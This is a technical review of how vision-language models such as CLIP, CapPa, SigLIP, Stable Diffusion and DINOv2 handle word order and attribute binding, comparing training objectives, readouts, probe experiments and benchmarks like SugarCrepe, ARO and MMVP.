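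The size of the gap depends on the decoder. Tschannen and colleagues also connected the frozen encoders to a frozen language model, T5, and trained only the layers linking the two. CapPa's lead on VQAv2 grew from 1.6 points to 6.5. That would make sense if the contrastive encoder held much of the same information in a form that is harder for a frozen language model to use. But limiting what training can change in the readout doesn't always widen the gap. With GPT-2, also frozen, and a smaller link, CapPa's lead in writing captions was smaller than with T5 or the new decoder.

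A direct test would run SugarCrepe on the frozen encoders with the same readout. Tschannen and colleagues also came close to this test when they froze the encoders and trained a new text encoder for each with a contrastive loss, which gave CapPa's image encoder a cosine readout. The resulting models were about equal on ImageNet, at 70.2% for CapPa and 70.0% for CLIP\*. They don't report SugarCrepe scores for these models. Those scores would have shown whether the captioner's advantage remains when the readout changes.

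Brown and colleagues used one readout for all their encoders on SugarCrepe, but they did not freeze the encoders. They first trained copies of the same image encoder with different objectives, using the same image collection and the same amount of computation. They then joined each copy to a language model and trained the two together to predict text, including captions. One further encoder had no training before this stage.

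| First training of the encoder | Swapped objects (%) | Swapped attributes (%) | All replaced and swapped details (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 73.5 | 84.2 | 78.8 |
| Self-supervised, on images alone | 73.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 |
| Cap | 71.0 | 85.1 | 78.4 |
| CapPa | 75.1 | 84.4 | 78.9 |
| None | 71.4 | 84.8 | 78.9 |

The choice of first objective made almost no difference to these scores. However, all the encoders finished with the same caption-prediction training, which could have made up for whatever contrastive training had left out. The results show that starting with contrastive training does no lasting harm to a model that later learns to predict captions, but a frozen contrastive encoder might still do worse.

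### Better captions under the same contrastive loss

In *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance*, Stone, Soltau and colleagues (2024) ran the converse experiment, keeping the contrastive loss, the single vector per image and the cosine similarity but improving the captions. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to rewrite the captions of a billion WebLI images, giving it each image, its old alt-text and the title of its web page. The new captions were about eight times as long. They also replaced the text encoder with a pretrained language model and finished with 500 training steps on hard negatives.

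The resulting model scored 89% on SugarCrepe's swapped objects and 94% on its swapped attributes, compared with 82% and 88% for the larger version of CapPa. Tschannen and colleagues had described relations between several things as "fundamentally hard" for contrastive training to learn. Stone and colleagues' scores contradict this, at least for the relations that SugarCrepe tests. Their model scores captions by cosine similarity, which does not directly favor plausible captions.

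Their smaller experiments help separate the three changes. On DOCCI, a set of nearly 15,000 photographs with long human-written descriptions, the model has to find the photograph for each description. With the original alt-texts and a text encoder trained from scratch, it ranked the right photograph first 53.5% of the time. New captions for the same images raised this to 75.6%, the pretrained text encoder alone raised it to 67.2%, and the two together raised it to 91.6%. The new captions alone account for the rise from 53.5% to 75.6%, since the images and the loss stayed the same. But DOCCI's descriptions average 136 words, so a model could find many of the photographs without using word order.

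On ARO, most of the gain on relations came from the hard negatives. Before training on them, the model with both other changes scored 82% on attribution and 65% on relations. Gemini scored 82% and 71% by choosing between the captions without seeing the image. After 500 steps with the hard negatives, the model reached 94% and 93%. Stone and colleagues had asked for false captions in the style of ARO, so the training resembled the test, as it had with NegCLIP. They report no SugarCrepe scores without the hard negatives, so it is unclear how well the model would have done with good captions alone.

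They also found bad labels in ARO that affect the older results. Their model did much worse on "to the left of" and "to the right of" than on most other relations, so they had a person check 100 of these cases. In 43 of them, the answer marked correct was wrong or ambiguous. Bad labels must therefore explain part of the earlier models' near-chance scores on these two relations.

### Sigmoid and combined losses

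SigLIP models use a different contrastive loss. They classify each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch, using a sigmoid function, instead of picking the true caption out of the batch. *Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) compared 20 models from the CLIP and SigLIP families on generated pictures of coloured objects. When the models had to choose between the true caption and one with the colours swapped, for pictures of two objects on a white background, the CLIP models scored 55% to 71% and the SigLIP models 69% to 74%.

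The sigmoid loss may not explain the best models' lead, because those models also all trained on WebLI. Sbrolli and colleagues attribute the lead to the combination of data and loss. Size matters too, since the large CLIP models scored about as well as the small SigLIP ones. CLIP\* trained on WebLI pairs with the ordinary loss and got only 63% on SugarCrepe's swaps, which is a little outside evidence that WebLI's alt-texts alone are not enough. However, none of these comparisons used the same training pairs and the same binding test for both losses.

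With three objects, the difference between the families disappears. There are six ways to assign the colours, so guessing gives 16.7%, and the 20 models scored between 14% and 19% on a white background. Three generative models, which take an image and text and produce text, scored between 82% and 90% on the same task. One of them, Gemma 3, had an unfair advantage because the researchers had discarded pictures whose colours it didn't name correctly. The other two, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, did about as well without that advantage. Their scores show that current models can do the task, but they differ from the contrastive models in size and data as well as in loss and readout, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

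Some models, such as CoCa, are trained with both a contrastive loss and a captioning loss. In Stone and colleagues' comparison, CoCa scored 48% on ARO's relations and 50% on its attributes, no better than guessing. SigLIP 2 also includes captioning in its training (*Masked Diffusion Captioning for Visual Feature Learning*, 2025). In Auto-Comp's test with two objects, the smallest SigLIP 2 model scored 73.0%, compared with 69.5% for its predecessor, but at two larger sizes the two generations scored within half a point of each other. Adding a captioning loss apparently does little for binding if the model still compares the image and the caption by cosine similarity.

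Some researchers now train image encoders without the contrastive loss. *OpenVision 2* (2025) reports that captioning alone works, and is often preferable, for training the encoders used in multimodal models. *Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?* (2026) found that captioning did better on chest X-rays than both the ordinary contrastive loss and the sigmoid loss when the model learned from whole images. The ranking changed with the spatial scale of the training, so the paper warns against comparing the losses without considering that scale. Neither result is directly about binding.

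### Image generators as caption scorers

Text-to-image models offer another comparison. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion learns to remove noise from a picture with the help of a caption. To use it as a scorer, one adds noise $\epsilon$ to a compressed version of the picture and lets the model predict that noise, once with each candidate caption. The caption that gives the smallest error wins. With $z_t$ for the noisy picture at noise level $t$, $\hat\epsilon$ for the model's prediction and $w_t$ for the weight of each level, the score is

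$$s(x,y)=-\sum_t w_t\,\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,y)\rVert^2$$

This approximates $\log p(x\mid y)$, the probability of the picture given the caption, whereas a captioner computes the probability of the caption given the picture. The difference matters for the text advantage, because

$$\log p(x\mid y)=\log p(x)+\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

and $p(x)$ is the same for all captions of one picture. The plausibility of the caption has dropped out. An ideal diffusion model would therefore rank the captions of a picture exactly as an ideal contrastive model would, which makes it a fairer rival to CLIP than a captioner is.

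In an early comparison, *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) reported that Stable Diffusion had a clearly better text score on Winoground than OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The two models share a text encoder, so the paper attributes the higher score to a better connection between words and images. If that is right, the contrastively trained text encoder had preserved enough information about word order for another network to use.

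Diffusion models' advantage over CLIP shrank in a wider test. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Stable Diffusion with five CLIP models on ten benchmarks. The newest version, Stable Diffusion 3 medium, did best on spatial positions. The diffusion models were about level with CLIP on the harder attribute tasks and worse at recognising objects and counting. The newest version was also less accurate overall than the older ones, 39% against 43%, although it is better at generating pictures with several objects.

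The readout is part of the reason. Jeong and colleagues had each model generate pictures from captions and then match the pictures to the captions. The models did well on their own pictures and worse on those of other versions, and the newest version lost up to 40 points. Matching also depended heavily on the noise level. With too little noise, the caption hardly affects the prediction, and with too much, the model replaces the original picture with a new one.

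Jeong and colleagues then left the newest model unchanged and fitted only the weights $w_t$ on 5% of a benchmark's examples, with another 5% for validation. The model's accuracy on a colour-binding test with simple shapes rose from 63% to 98%. The network could already distinguish the captions at some noise levels, but equal weights had hidden this. On a test of spatial relations between objects, the same procedure raised accuracy only from 30% to 42%.

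## Attribute binding inside CLIP's embeddings

CLIP could mix up swapped colours because its embeddings, the single vectors it computes for an image or a caption, don't record which colour belongs to which shape. That would mean contrastive training has produced encoders that can't bind colours to shapes. Another possibility is that the embeddings do record the pairing, but the cosine similarity between image and caption doesn't reflect it. In that case, each encoder can bind separately, but training has failed to align how the two represent the pairing.

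### Reading colours from one embedding

Koishigarina and colleagues tested CLIP's image and caption vectors separately for attribute binding. Their CLEVR pictures show two of three shapes (cube, sphere and cylinder), each in one of eight colours. For each shape, they trained one linear probe on CLIP's frozen image vectors to predict that shape's colour, and another on the caption vectors. The test scenes paired coloured objects in combinations the probes hadn't seen, although each object, such as a brown cube, appeared in training. They repeated the experiment with PUG:SPARE, a set of rendered scenes of two animals in different, mostly unnatural colours.

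| Test scenes (% correct) | CLIP, right or swapped caption | Probe on image vectors | Probe on caption vectors | CLIP with a learned matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50 |
| CLEVR | 58 | 96 | 100 | 95 |
| PUG:SPARE | 50 | 95 | 100 | 94 |

CLIP's 58% on CLEVR is weak evidence that it can match colours to shapes. It scored 49% on the scenes reserved for training, which were just as new to it. The test portion also had only 19 combinations of objects.

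The probes do far better, but 12.5% is too low a baseline for them. Suppose a probe could tell which two colours were in a CLEVR scene but not which one belonged to the cube. It would be right whenever both objects had the same colour, which happens in one scene in eight, and half the time otherwise:

$$\tfrac18\cdot 1+\tfrac78\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{9}{16}\approx 56\%$$

As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues reset the encoders to random weights and trained them to identify which colours a scene contained, but not which object had each one. Probes on these encoders still got 66% right for images and 85% for captions. CLIP's own vectors do better, so the researchers conclude that encoders of this kind lack the structure needed for binding. But 85% is well above 56%, so the control's text encoder kept much of the binding information even though its training didn't reward this. A high probe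 score therefore doesn't show that the training objective taught a model to bind.

The two encoders differ more clearly in crowded scenes. As the number of objects rose to ten, the caption probes stayed above 80%, while the image probes fell from about 90% to about 60%. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that captions are easier because each object has its own words, whereas objects in a picture can overlap.

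### One matrix on the text side

The last column of the table comes from a small change to the comparison. Koishigarina and colleagues kept both encoders frozen and learned a matrix $A$ that multiplies the caption vector $v$ before the comparison with the image vector $u$:

$$s(u,v)=u^{\mathsf T}Av$$

If the matrix $A$ leaves every vector unchanged, this is CLIP's usual score. The matrix has about 590,000 entries, compared with 428 million parameters in CLIP, and it raised performance on CLEVR from 58% to 95%.

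The success of the probes goes a long way towards explaining this result. Let $p_{oc}$ be the direction in which the image probe looks for object $o$ in colour $c$, and $q_{oc}$ the corresponding direction for captions. One possible matrix is

$$A=\sum_{o,c}p_{oc}\,q_{oc}^{\mathsf T},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad u^{\mathsf T}Av=\sum_{o,c}(p_{oc}^{\mathsf T}u)(q_{oc}^{\mathsf T}v)$$

This score is high when the image and the caption agree on the colour of each object. If linear probes work on both the image and the caption embeddings, a matrix like this should work too, so the learned matrix isn't independent evidence of binding. It does show how poorly CLIP's own training aligned the two kinds of embedding. On CLEVR, the cosine similarity between the image probes and the caption probes was 0.20, and it rose to 0.75 after the matrix transformed the caption embeddings.

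Koishigarina and colleagues added swapped captions to the training batches, but the matrix also reached 95% on CLEVR without them. CLEVR has only 192 possible combinations of objects, so an ordinary batch often contains the swapped caption. This fits the argument that the contrastive loss teaches binding when the batches lead it to penalise confusion about which attributes belong to which object.

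The gains are smaller on photographs. A matrix trained on COCO captions and hard negatives raised a smaller CLIP model's accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped captions from 62% to 74%. NegCLIP, which had all its weights retrained, reached 75%. A matrix trained without hard negatives reached 69%, so more than half of the gain came from ordinary training on COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's captions. The matrix also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, where the model only has to name one object, from 56% to 46%.

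An older test shows a more serious limit. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) left some coloured objects, such as the brown cube, out of the training pictures. Koishigarina and colleagues report that Lewis and colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP model got 0.25% right on the test, and the learned matrix got 1.29% on the same data. Guessing would do much better, so both models must have regularly scored a wrong caption above the right one, perhaps a caption describing an object they had seen in training.

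Koishigarina and colleagues object that this test measures generalisation to new pairs as well as binding, which is fair. They also object that its captions mention only one object. They argue that "yellow cube" matches a picture of a yellow sphere and a red cube better than "yellow sphere" does, because it covers more of the scene. That argument only makes sense for a model that already treats captions as bags of words, since the picture doesn't contain a yellow cube.

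The formula for $A$ shows why the held-out pairs are hard. The brown cube has its own term in the sum, and no training picture provides the information to set it. The matrix could handle a brown cube only if the encoders built its vector from "brown" and "cube" in a regular way.

### Scenes as sums of objects

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* investigates how CLIP builds these vectors. For each object, the paper averages the embeddings of all scenes that contain it. The embedding of a two-object scene is then close to the sum of two such averages:

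$$f(\text{red cube, blue sphere})\approx u_{\text{red cube}}+u_{\text{blue sphere}}$$

With separate averages for each position in the scene, these sums account for 84% of the variation among CLIP's image embeddings of the coloured animals and 92% among its caption embeddings.

The sums also make it possible to edit a scene. Subtracting the vector for a red cube and adding the vector for a green cube should give the embedding of the same scene with a green cube instead. On CLEVR, the nearest real embedding was the intended one almost every time if the two objects differed in both colour and shape. If they shared a colour or a shape, the success rate fell to 38%. The paper suggests that the vectors of similar objects overlap, which makes it hard to remove one object without disturbing the other.

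If each object's vector were only the sum of its attribute vectors, swapping two objects' colours would leave the total unchanged, and the embedding would not preserve binding. CLIP's object vectors contain only a little more than that sum. Sums of separate attribute vectors account for 71% of the variation among image embeddings and 84% among caption embeddings, and treating objects as units adds only 13 and 8 percentage points, respectively. A probe can learn to rely on this small remainder, but cosine similarity doesn't weight it separately, so the much larger part shared by the original and colour-swapped captions tends to dominate the score.

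### Untrained encoders and the limits of probes

"Random" means different things in these two papers' tables of probe scores. For Koishigarina and colleagues, it is the 12% expected from guessing. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, it appears to be an untrained encoder with random weights. Probes on that encoder score 82% for captions and 90% for the coloured animals, compared with 99% and 98% for CLIP.

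These figures overstate the untrained encoder's performance. The paper measured them on reconstructed scenes, which are sums of two averaged object vectors, rather than on the encoder's actual output. Reconstructing a scene requires knowing which objects are in it, and averaging removes differences in position and background, so the probe has an easier task. On the actual output, the untrained encoders scored 60% for captions and 71% for images, compared with 100% and 96% for CLIP. For the coloured animals, CLIP's image encoder scored only 88%, according to the appendix.

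Even 60% is a high score for an untrained network, because a scene counts as correct only if the probe ranks every object in it above every object that isn't there. Random weights scramble an input without erasing it, so different scenes still get different vectors, and the probe learns from labelled examples which vectors go with which objects. An untrained encoder is therefore a better baseline than guessing, and training CLIP added 17 to 40 points over that baseline.

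Some of the paper's other tests are also less informative than they seem. Subtracting the vectors of the objects in a scene reduced the probe's accuracy on CLIP's images from 96% to 1%, which the paper takes as evidence that these vectors are responsible for the probe's success. But a linear probe relies largely on differences between averages, and the subtraction removes the averages. It also reduced the probe's accuracy on the untrained image encoder to zero.

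The paper's control subtracted the vectors of other objects according to a fixed list. For a red cube, for example, it might always subtract the vector of a green sphere. The subtracted vector then depends on which objects are in the scene, so subtracting it adds that information to the embedding. This probably explains why the control raised the untrained text encoder's score from 60% to 93%.

A visual search task gives better evidence that CLIP's training contributes to attribute binding. Koishigarina and colleagues made pictures of green spheres and red cubes, and added one red sphere to half of the pictures. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors detected whether the red sphere was present with more than 80% accuracy, with up to 35 objects in the picture. With an untrained encoder, the classifier did no better than chance. An encoder could in principle solve this task by counting,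 because red objects outnumber cubes by one when the red sphere is present, but the count would have to be very exact.

CLIP also performed at chance on this task when choosing between a caption that mentioned the red sphere and one that didn't.

### A rule that both encoders can share

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* also proposes a reason why CLIP's two encoders don't agree. If both computed the vector for a red cube from "red" and "cube" by the same simple rule, they would tend to agree on combinations that were rare or absent in training. If each had instead learned a separate vector for every combination, nothing would make them agree on a new one.

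To test for a simple rule, the paper trained a small neural network to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, and tested it on scenes made only of objects left out of its training. Probes recovered the separate attributes from the predicted embeddings with 97% accuracy for images and 100% for captions, but recovered the whole objects only 17% of the time for images and 21% for captions. Two other prediction methods based on decision trees did no better.

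DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, shows the same pattern. Its scene embeddings are also close to sums of object vectors, and probes can read the objects from them, but the small network's predictions recovered objects only 10% of the time. Matching images to captions therefore can't be the only cause of the irregular rule. Still, a loss that rewarded agreement on bindings might have led CLIP's encoders to a simpler rule.

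The encoders that the paper trained from scratch with the same contrastive loss learned a regular rule. One encoder processed a synthetic scene, written as a sequence of symbols and containing up to two objects, and the other processed a description of a single attribute or object. The test scenes contained only objects that had never appeared in training. With 400 possible objects, the models recognised new objects reliably after training on about half of them. With 2,500 or more, training on about 30% was generally enough, and with 125,000, accuracy jumped to nearly 100% as the share of objects used in training rose from 30% to 40%. Encoders trained on pictures of coloured squares with coloured borders gave similar results.

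The training differed from CLIP's in its negatives as well as its coverage. The batches contained many hard negatives, including objects that were wrong in only one attribute and objects made by swapping attributes within a scene. The contrastive loss produced binding with these batches, but the experiment doesn't show that enough ordinary web captions would have the same effect.

In the models that generalised, a simple rule did describe the embeddings. It adds a product to the sum of the attributes, which for one object looks like this:

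$$u_{\text{red cube}}\approx u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{cube}}+v_{\text{red}}\odot v_{\text{cube}}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Swapping the colours changes the product term, so a red cube with a blue sphere has a different total from a blue cube with a red sphere. A version that multiplies across both objects fitted best. Among about 500 models with different settings, those whose embeddings fitted this rule better were also better at recognising new objects. The rule did not recover objects from CLIP's or DINOv2's embeddings.

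The comparison with CLIP is not entirely fair, however. The picture sets used for CLIP contain only 24 coloured shapes or 96 coloured animals, so the small network had few examples to learn a rule from. The models trained from scratch also needed more coverage when there were few possible objects. CLIP's rule may therefore be somewhat simpler than the 17% suggests.

### The impossibility argument

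If the proof in *Is CLIP ideal?* holds, no training could give a model like CLIP a fully satisfactory embedding space. The paper assumes that each image and each text becomes one vector of length 1, that cosine similarity scores how well an image and a text match, and that ideal encoders can place every vector wherever it fits best.

Write $i(\cdot)$ for image vectors and $t(\cdot)$ for text vectors. The paper first requires the space to represent what an image contains. For a picture of objects $x$ and $y$, the text for $x$ must score above the text for an absent object $z$. Changing an object's attribute from $a$ to $b$ must also leave its picture closer to the original than to a picture of another object:

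$$i(x,y)\cdot t(x)>i(x,y)\cdot t(z),\qquad i(x_a)\cdot i(x_b)>i(x_a)\cdot i(y)$$

For binding, the main requirement is that swapping the attributes of two objects changes the embedding:

$$i(x_a,y_b)\cdot i(x_b,y_a)<1$$

Other requirements cover spatial relations and negation. The paper claims that no space that meets the content requirements can also meet those on binding, spatial relations or negation.

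The argument against binding starts with a lemma that the embedding of two objects must be a weighted sum of their individual embeddings. The proof solves for the vector that is as similar as possible to the two objects present and as dissimilar as possible to all the others. But the content requirement is only that objects in the picture score higher than absent ones. Many vectors other than the optimal one meet this requirement, and they leave room for binding.

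A small example shows this. Give every object, every colour and every pair of object and colour its own axis, at right angles to the rest. Represent a red cube and a blue sphere by a vector with 1 on the axes for cube and sphere, a small number $\varepsilon$ on the axes for red and blue, and $\varepsilon$ again on the axes for "red cube" and "blue sphere", and scale the result to length 1. The swapped scene has the same entries except on the axes for pairs, so the cosine similarity between the two scenes is

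$$\frac{2+2\varepsilon^2}{2+4\varepsilon^2}<1$$

The text "cube", which has a 1 on its own axis, still scores higher than the name of an absent object, and a red cube is still closer to a blue cube than to a sphere. The same embedding can therefore meet the requirements on both content and binding. For CLEVR's three shapes and eight colours, this embedding needs 35 axes, and CLIP's vectors have at least 512.

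The lemma also relies on the doubtful approximation that the objects' vectors sum to roughly zero because random vectors point in all directions. The average of many random unit vectors is close to zero, but the sum of $M$ of them has a length of about $\sqrt M$. For 100 objects, the sum is about 10 times as long as any single vector.

Giving each pair its own axis quickly becomes impractical as the number of objects grows. The models trained from scratch in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* show that it isn't necessary. They also used one vector per scene and cosine similarity, and their 512-number vectors were enough to recognise both attributes and whole objects, with up to 125,000 possible objects. The paper presents this as evidence that the two abilities don't conflict. Koishigarina and colleagues got 100% on CLEVR when they retrained all of CLIP's weights with swapped captions,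 so CLIP's architecture can also learn to bind in a small world.

These results answer the claim about binding, at least for scenes of two objects, but not the claims about spatial relations and negation. CLIP scored 31% on What'sUp, a test of spatial relations, and still scored 31% with Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix trained on swapped nouns and adjectives. Training the matrix on spatial captions raised the score to 54%.

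The impossibility argument is more useful as a description of the existing CLIP model than as a proof. CLIP's scene embeddings are nearly sums of object vectors, and its object vectors are nearly sums of attribute vectors, so most of each embedding has a form that doesn't preserve which attributes belong to which objects.

### One summary vector or many patches

CLIP compares the caption with a single image vector, which comes from a summary token for the whole image. Its image encoder also computes a vector for each patch of the image, called a patch token.

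Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much binding information each kind of token holds. Let $O$ be the list of which possible objects are present in a scene, and $Z$ the representation. Their measure is the share of the uncertainty about $O$ that $Z$ removes:

$$\beta(Z)=1-\frac{H(O\mid Z)}{H(O)}$$

Here $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about $O$ in bits before seeing $Z$, and $H(O\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. They estimated $H(O\mid Z)$ from the loss of a trained probe. A weak probe overestimates it, so the measured share is a lower bound, apart from sampling error.

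The DINOv2 test used pictures that each had 18 objects in six colours and six shapes. The right-hand column of the table shows the measure without what the probe could learn from knowing which colours and shapes are present.

| Representation and probe | Binding information recovered (%) | Beyond colours and shapes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear probe | 14.3 | 0.8 |
| Summary token, quadratic probe | 44.9 | 37.9 |
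| Summary token, deep network | 48.5 | 42.4 |
| Patch tokens, attention probe | 92.2 | 94.1 |

Even the deep network recovered less than half of the information from the summary token, while the patch tokens held nearly all of it. The linear probe recovered almost nothing beyond the colours and shapes. Koishigarina and colleagues' linear probes did so well on CLIP partly because their main test had two objects in each picture.

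The quadratic probe multiplies pairs of coordinates. A version that used the same weights for each colour regardless of shape, and for each shape regardless of colour, lost only a little accuracy. This suggests that DINOv2 encodes combinations of colour and shape in a fairly regular way. That is hard to reconcile with the irregular rule that *How can embedding models bind concepts?* found in the same family of models. But Huang and colleagues trained their probes on all 64 possible objects. Testing the shared weights on objects left out of training would show whether the two results conflict.

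Huang and colleagues give CLIP figures only for the summary token combined with the average of the patch tokens. By the measure that leaves out colours and shapes, this combination held 68% of the binding information in CLEVR scenes, compared with 61% for DINOv2. On a larger range of coloured shapes, standard CLIP reached 48% and DINOv2 42%. On photographs, CLIP did slightly better than DINOv2 for colours and slightly worse for a broader set of attributes. The models differ in training data as well as objective, but these results don't suggest that contrastive training leaves the image encoder with unusually little binding information.

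If much of this information is in the patches, a comparison that uses them should do better. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* without retraining the encoders. They cut each image into many overlapping crops and split each caption into phrases, such as "black cat" and "white dog". They then found the most similar crop for each phrase and for the full caption, and averaged the similarities. Each test item has two rendered scenes and two captions, and they used the strict group score, for which guessing gives 16.67.

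| Model (group score) | Average | Colour | Size | Material | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| CLIP with crops and phrases | 24.9 | 76.5 | 4.7 | 15.7 | 2.5 |
| SigLIP 2-G | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| SigLIP 2-G with crops and phrases | 56.4 | 96.2 | 18.1 | 91.7 | 19.7 |

The scores of SigLIP 2-G, the largest version of SigLIP 2, rose greatly for colour and material but stayed close to chance for size and quantity. Size was likely to be difficult for the method, because a small cube in a tight crop looks much like a large one.

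The gains don't show that the encoders bind attributes to objects, because cropping can isolate each object with its attributes. A crop of only the red cube has one colour and one shape, so an encoder that treated it as the bag {red, cube} would still match it better with "red cube" than with "blue cube". Dividing the caption into phrases isolates each object's description in the same way.

Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that this method imposes the structure from outside. In a second experiment, they trained a small transformer on COCO to score an image against a caption, using the frozen encoders' vectors for every patch and every word. This raised the average score from 1.4 to 15.1 for CLIP, still slightly below chance, and from 8.5 to 30.0 for Perception Encoder, a more recent two-encoder model. When the same transformer received only the single image and caption vectors, CLIP averaged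 1.2. Fine-tuning all of CLIP on COCO left its average at 1.4.

The second experiment uses no crops or ready-made phrases, but it addresses only part of the objection. Each patch vector still corresponds to a particular place in the image, so the transformer can learn to look up the colour at the cube's location. The frozen encoder keeps colours and shapes in the right places, but the added transformer may still be doing the binding.

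Single vectors failed in Miranda and colleagues' test but worked with Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix, perhaps because only the matrix was tested on the kinds of images it was trained on. Koishigarina and colleagues used rendered scenes for both, while Miranda and colleagues trained on photographs and tested on rendered shapes. Using the patches may mainly help a model apply what it has learned to unfamiliar pictures. Single vectors can do well on more familiar material, as they did in Stone and colleagues' model on SugarCrepe's swaps.

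Access to the patches alone isn't enough either. Song, Zhang and colleagues (*BindCLIP*, 2026) tried matching each word with CLIP's frozen patches by cosine similarity, without any training. Every version scored below ordinary CLIP on SugarCrepe. They explain that such a score only measures whether some patch matches each word, so "red" and "cube" can each match a patch even if the red object is a sphere. CLIP's loss also never compares individual patches with individual words.

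Their own method learns to divide the patches among the words, so that giving a patch to one word leaves less of it for the others. This raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped attributes from 62.3% to 65.5%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. The gain for replaced relations was clearer, from 66.9% to 71.4%. Miranda and colleagues' transformer, which has about 25 times as many trainable parameters, raised CLIP's accuracy on all of SugarCrepe's swaps from 63% to 76% after training on COCO. Fine-tuning CLIP itself on the same captions gave 69%, so using patches and words accounts for roughly seven points of the 13-point gain on photographs.

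## Images that CLIP confuses and a self-supervised model separates

The tests of word order and binding depend on captions. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked instead for visibly different images that CLIP's image encoder represents almost identically. They used a second model, DINOv2, to decide automatically whether two images look different. *Beyond Compression* (2026) describes DINOv2 as combining self-distillation with masked image modelling, without captions. In self-distillation, the network learns to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself when the two are given different crops of the same image. In masked image modelling, it learns to match the copy's output for patches hidden from it.

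### The search and the MMVP benchmark

Tong and colleagues searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images, for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. They called these CLIP-blind pairs and reasoned that if two images look different but have nearly the same CLIP vector, CLIP must have encoded at least one of them ambiguously.

The researchers then inspected each image pair for a visual detail that differed and wrote a question about it, such as whether a dog is facing left or right, or whether a butterfly's wings are open or closed. The benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs and 300 questions. With GPT-4's help, they sorted the details into nine kinds: orientation, the presence of a feature, an object's state, number, position, colour, physical structure, printed text and viewpoint.

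Both images in a pair come with the same question and two options, but the right answers differ. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing gives 25%. A model that sees no difference between the images and answers consistently will give the same answer twice, getting half of the questions right but none of the pairs. A model can therefore score below 25% just because it doesn't see the differences between the images.

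In late 2023, GPT-4V got 38.7% of the pairs right and LLaVA-1.5, an open model, got 24.7%. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat random guessing. Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly on average, so they got at least 91% of the pairs right.

Recent papers such as *ESC* (2026) and *DreamRealm* (2026) still use MMVP, but there seem to be no published scores for the strongest models of 2025 and 2026. Papers also differ in which scores they report. *DreamRealm* gives the share of questions answered correctly as well as the share of pairs, and guessing gets 50% of the questions right.

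Other tests suggest that models have improved greatly since 2023. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) tests detailed image perception. On the measure where models score lowest, GPT-4o got 12.6, GPT-5.5 got 55.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 69.0. But *MVI-Bench* (2025), which pairs ordinary images with visually misleading ones, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 62.5% of the questions about the misleading images correctly. In one category, it scored 68% and people scored 98%. Newer models also often have different encoders, so better scores wouldn't show that the original CLIP encoder was adequate. For example, *AppCon-Bench* (2026) notes that Qwen3-VL uses an encoder based on SigLIP 2, while the older LLaVA-1.6 used one based on CLIP.

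### Is CLIP's encoder to blame?

Tong and colleagues attribute the errors to the encoder. Part of their evidence comes from a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, which tests CLIP-type models directly by having them match two images to two short descriptions. It has 15 pairs for each of the nine kinds of detail. CLIP matched 19.3% of the pairs correctly, SigLIP matched 37.8%, and EVA-02, a CLIP-type model with five billion parameters, matched 33.3%. Tong and colleagues conclude that more data and larger networks help only with colour and state.

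That conclusion rests on only 15 pairs. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) points out that a single pair moves the score for one kind of detail by 6.67 points. Two versions of CLIP that differ mainly in image resolution scored 53% and 20% on colour. *un²CLIP* (2025) notes that the pairs were adversarial to the original CLIP model. CLIP's low score therefore partly reflects how the pairs were selected, and some of SigLIP's lead may too. The search proves that such pairs exist, but not that they are common, and CLIP and DINOv2 could agree about most other images.

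Tong and colleagues also compared CLIP's scores on the nine kinds of detail with those of multimodal models. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which use CLIP's encoder. But it was also 0.72 for Gemini and 0.79 for Bard, whose encoders Google had not disclosed. The scores may correlate because some kinds of detail are hard for most models, and nine data points are too few to rule this out.

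Tong and colleagues' experiments with LLaVA, which passes the encoder's patch vectors through a small adapter to a language model, are more informative. They mixed DINOv2's vectors with CLIP's, either by adding them in different proportions or by interleaving the two sets.

| Model and image vectors | MMVP pairs correct (%) |
|---|---|
| LLaVA, CLIP | 5.5 |
| LLaVA, CLIP at higher resolution | 6.0 |
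| LLaVA, 25% CLIP and 75% DINOv2 | 18.7 |
| LLaVA, DINOv2 | 13.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, CLIP at higher resolution | 24.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, CLIP and DINOv2 interleaved at higher resolution | 31.3 |

Adding DINOv2 clearly helps the first LLaVA, but moving to LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP as the only encoder raised the score by almost 19 points, more than any mixture of CLIP and DINOv2 did. LLaVA-1.5 has a newer language model and trained on more varied instructions. Much of the original failure therefore came from how the model used CLIP's vectors. The search had selected pairs that DINOv2 separates, yet LLaVA with DINOv2 alone got only 13.4%, because a difference between two vectors is of little use if the language model hasn't learned what it means.

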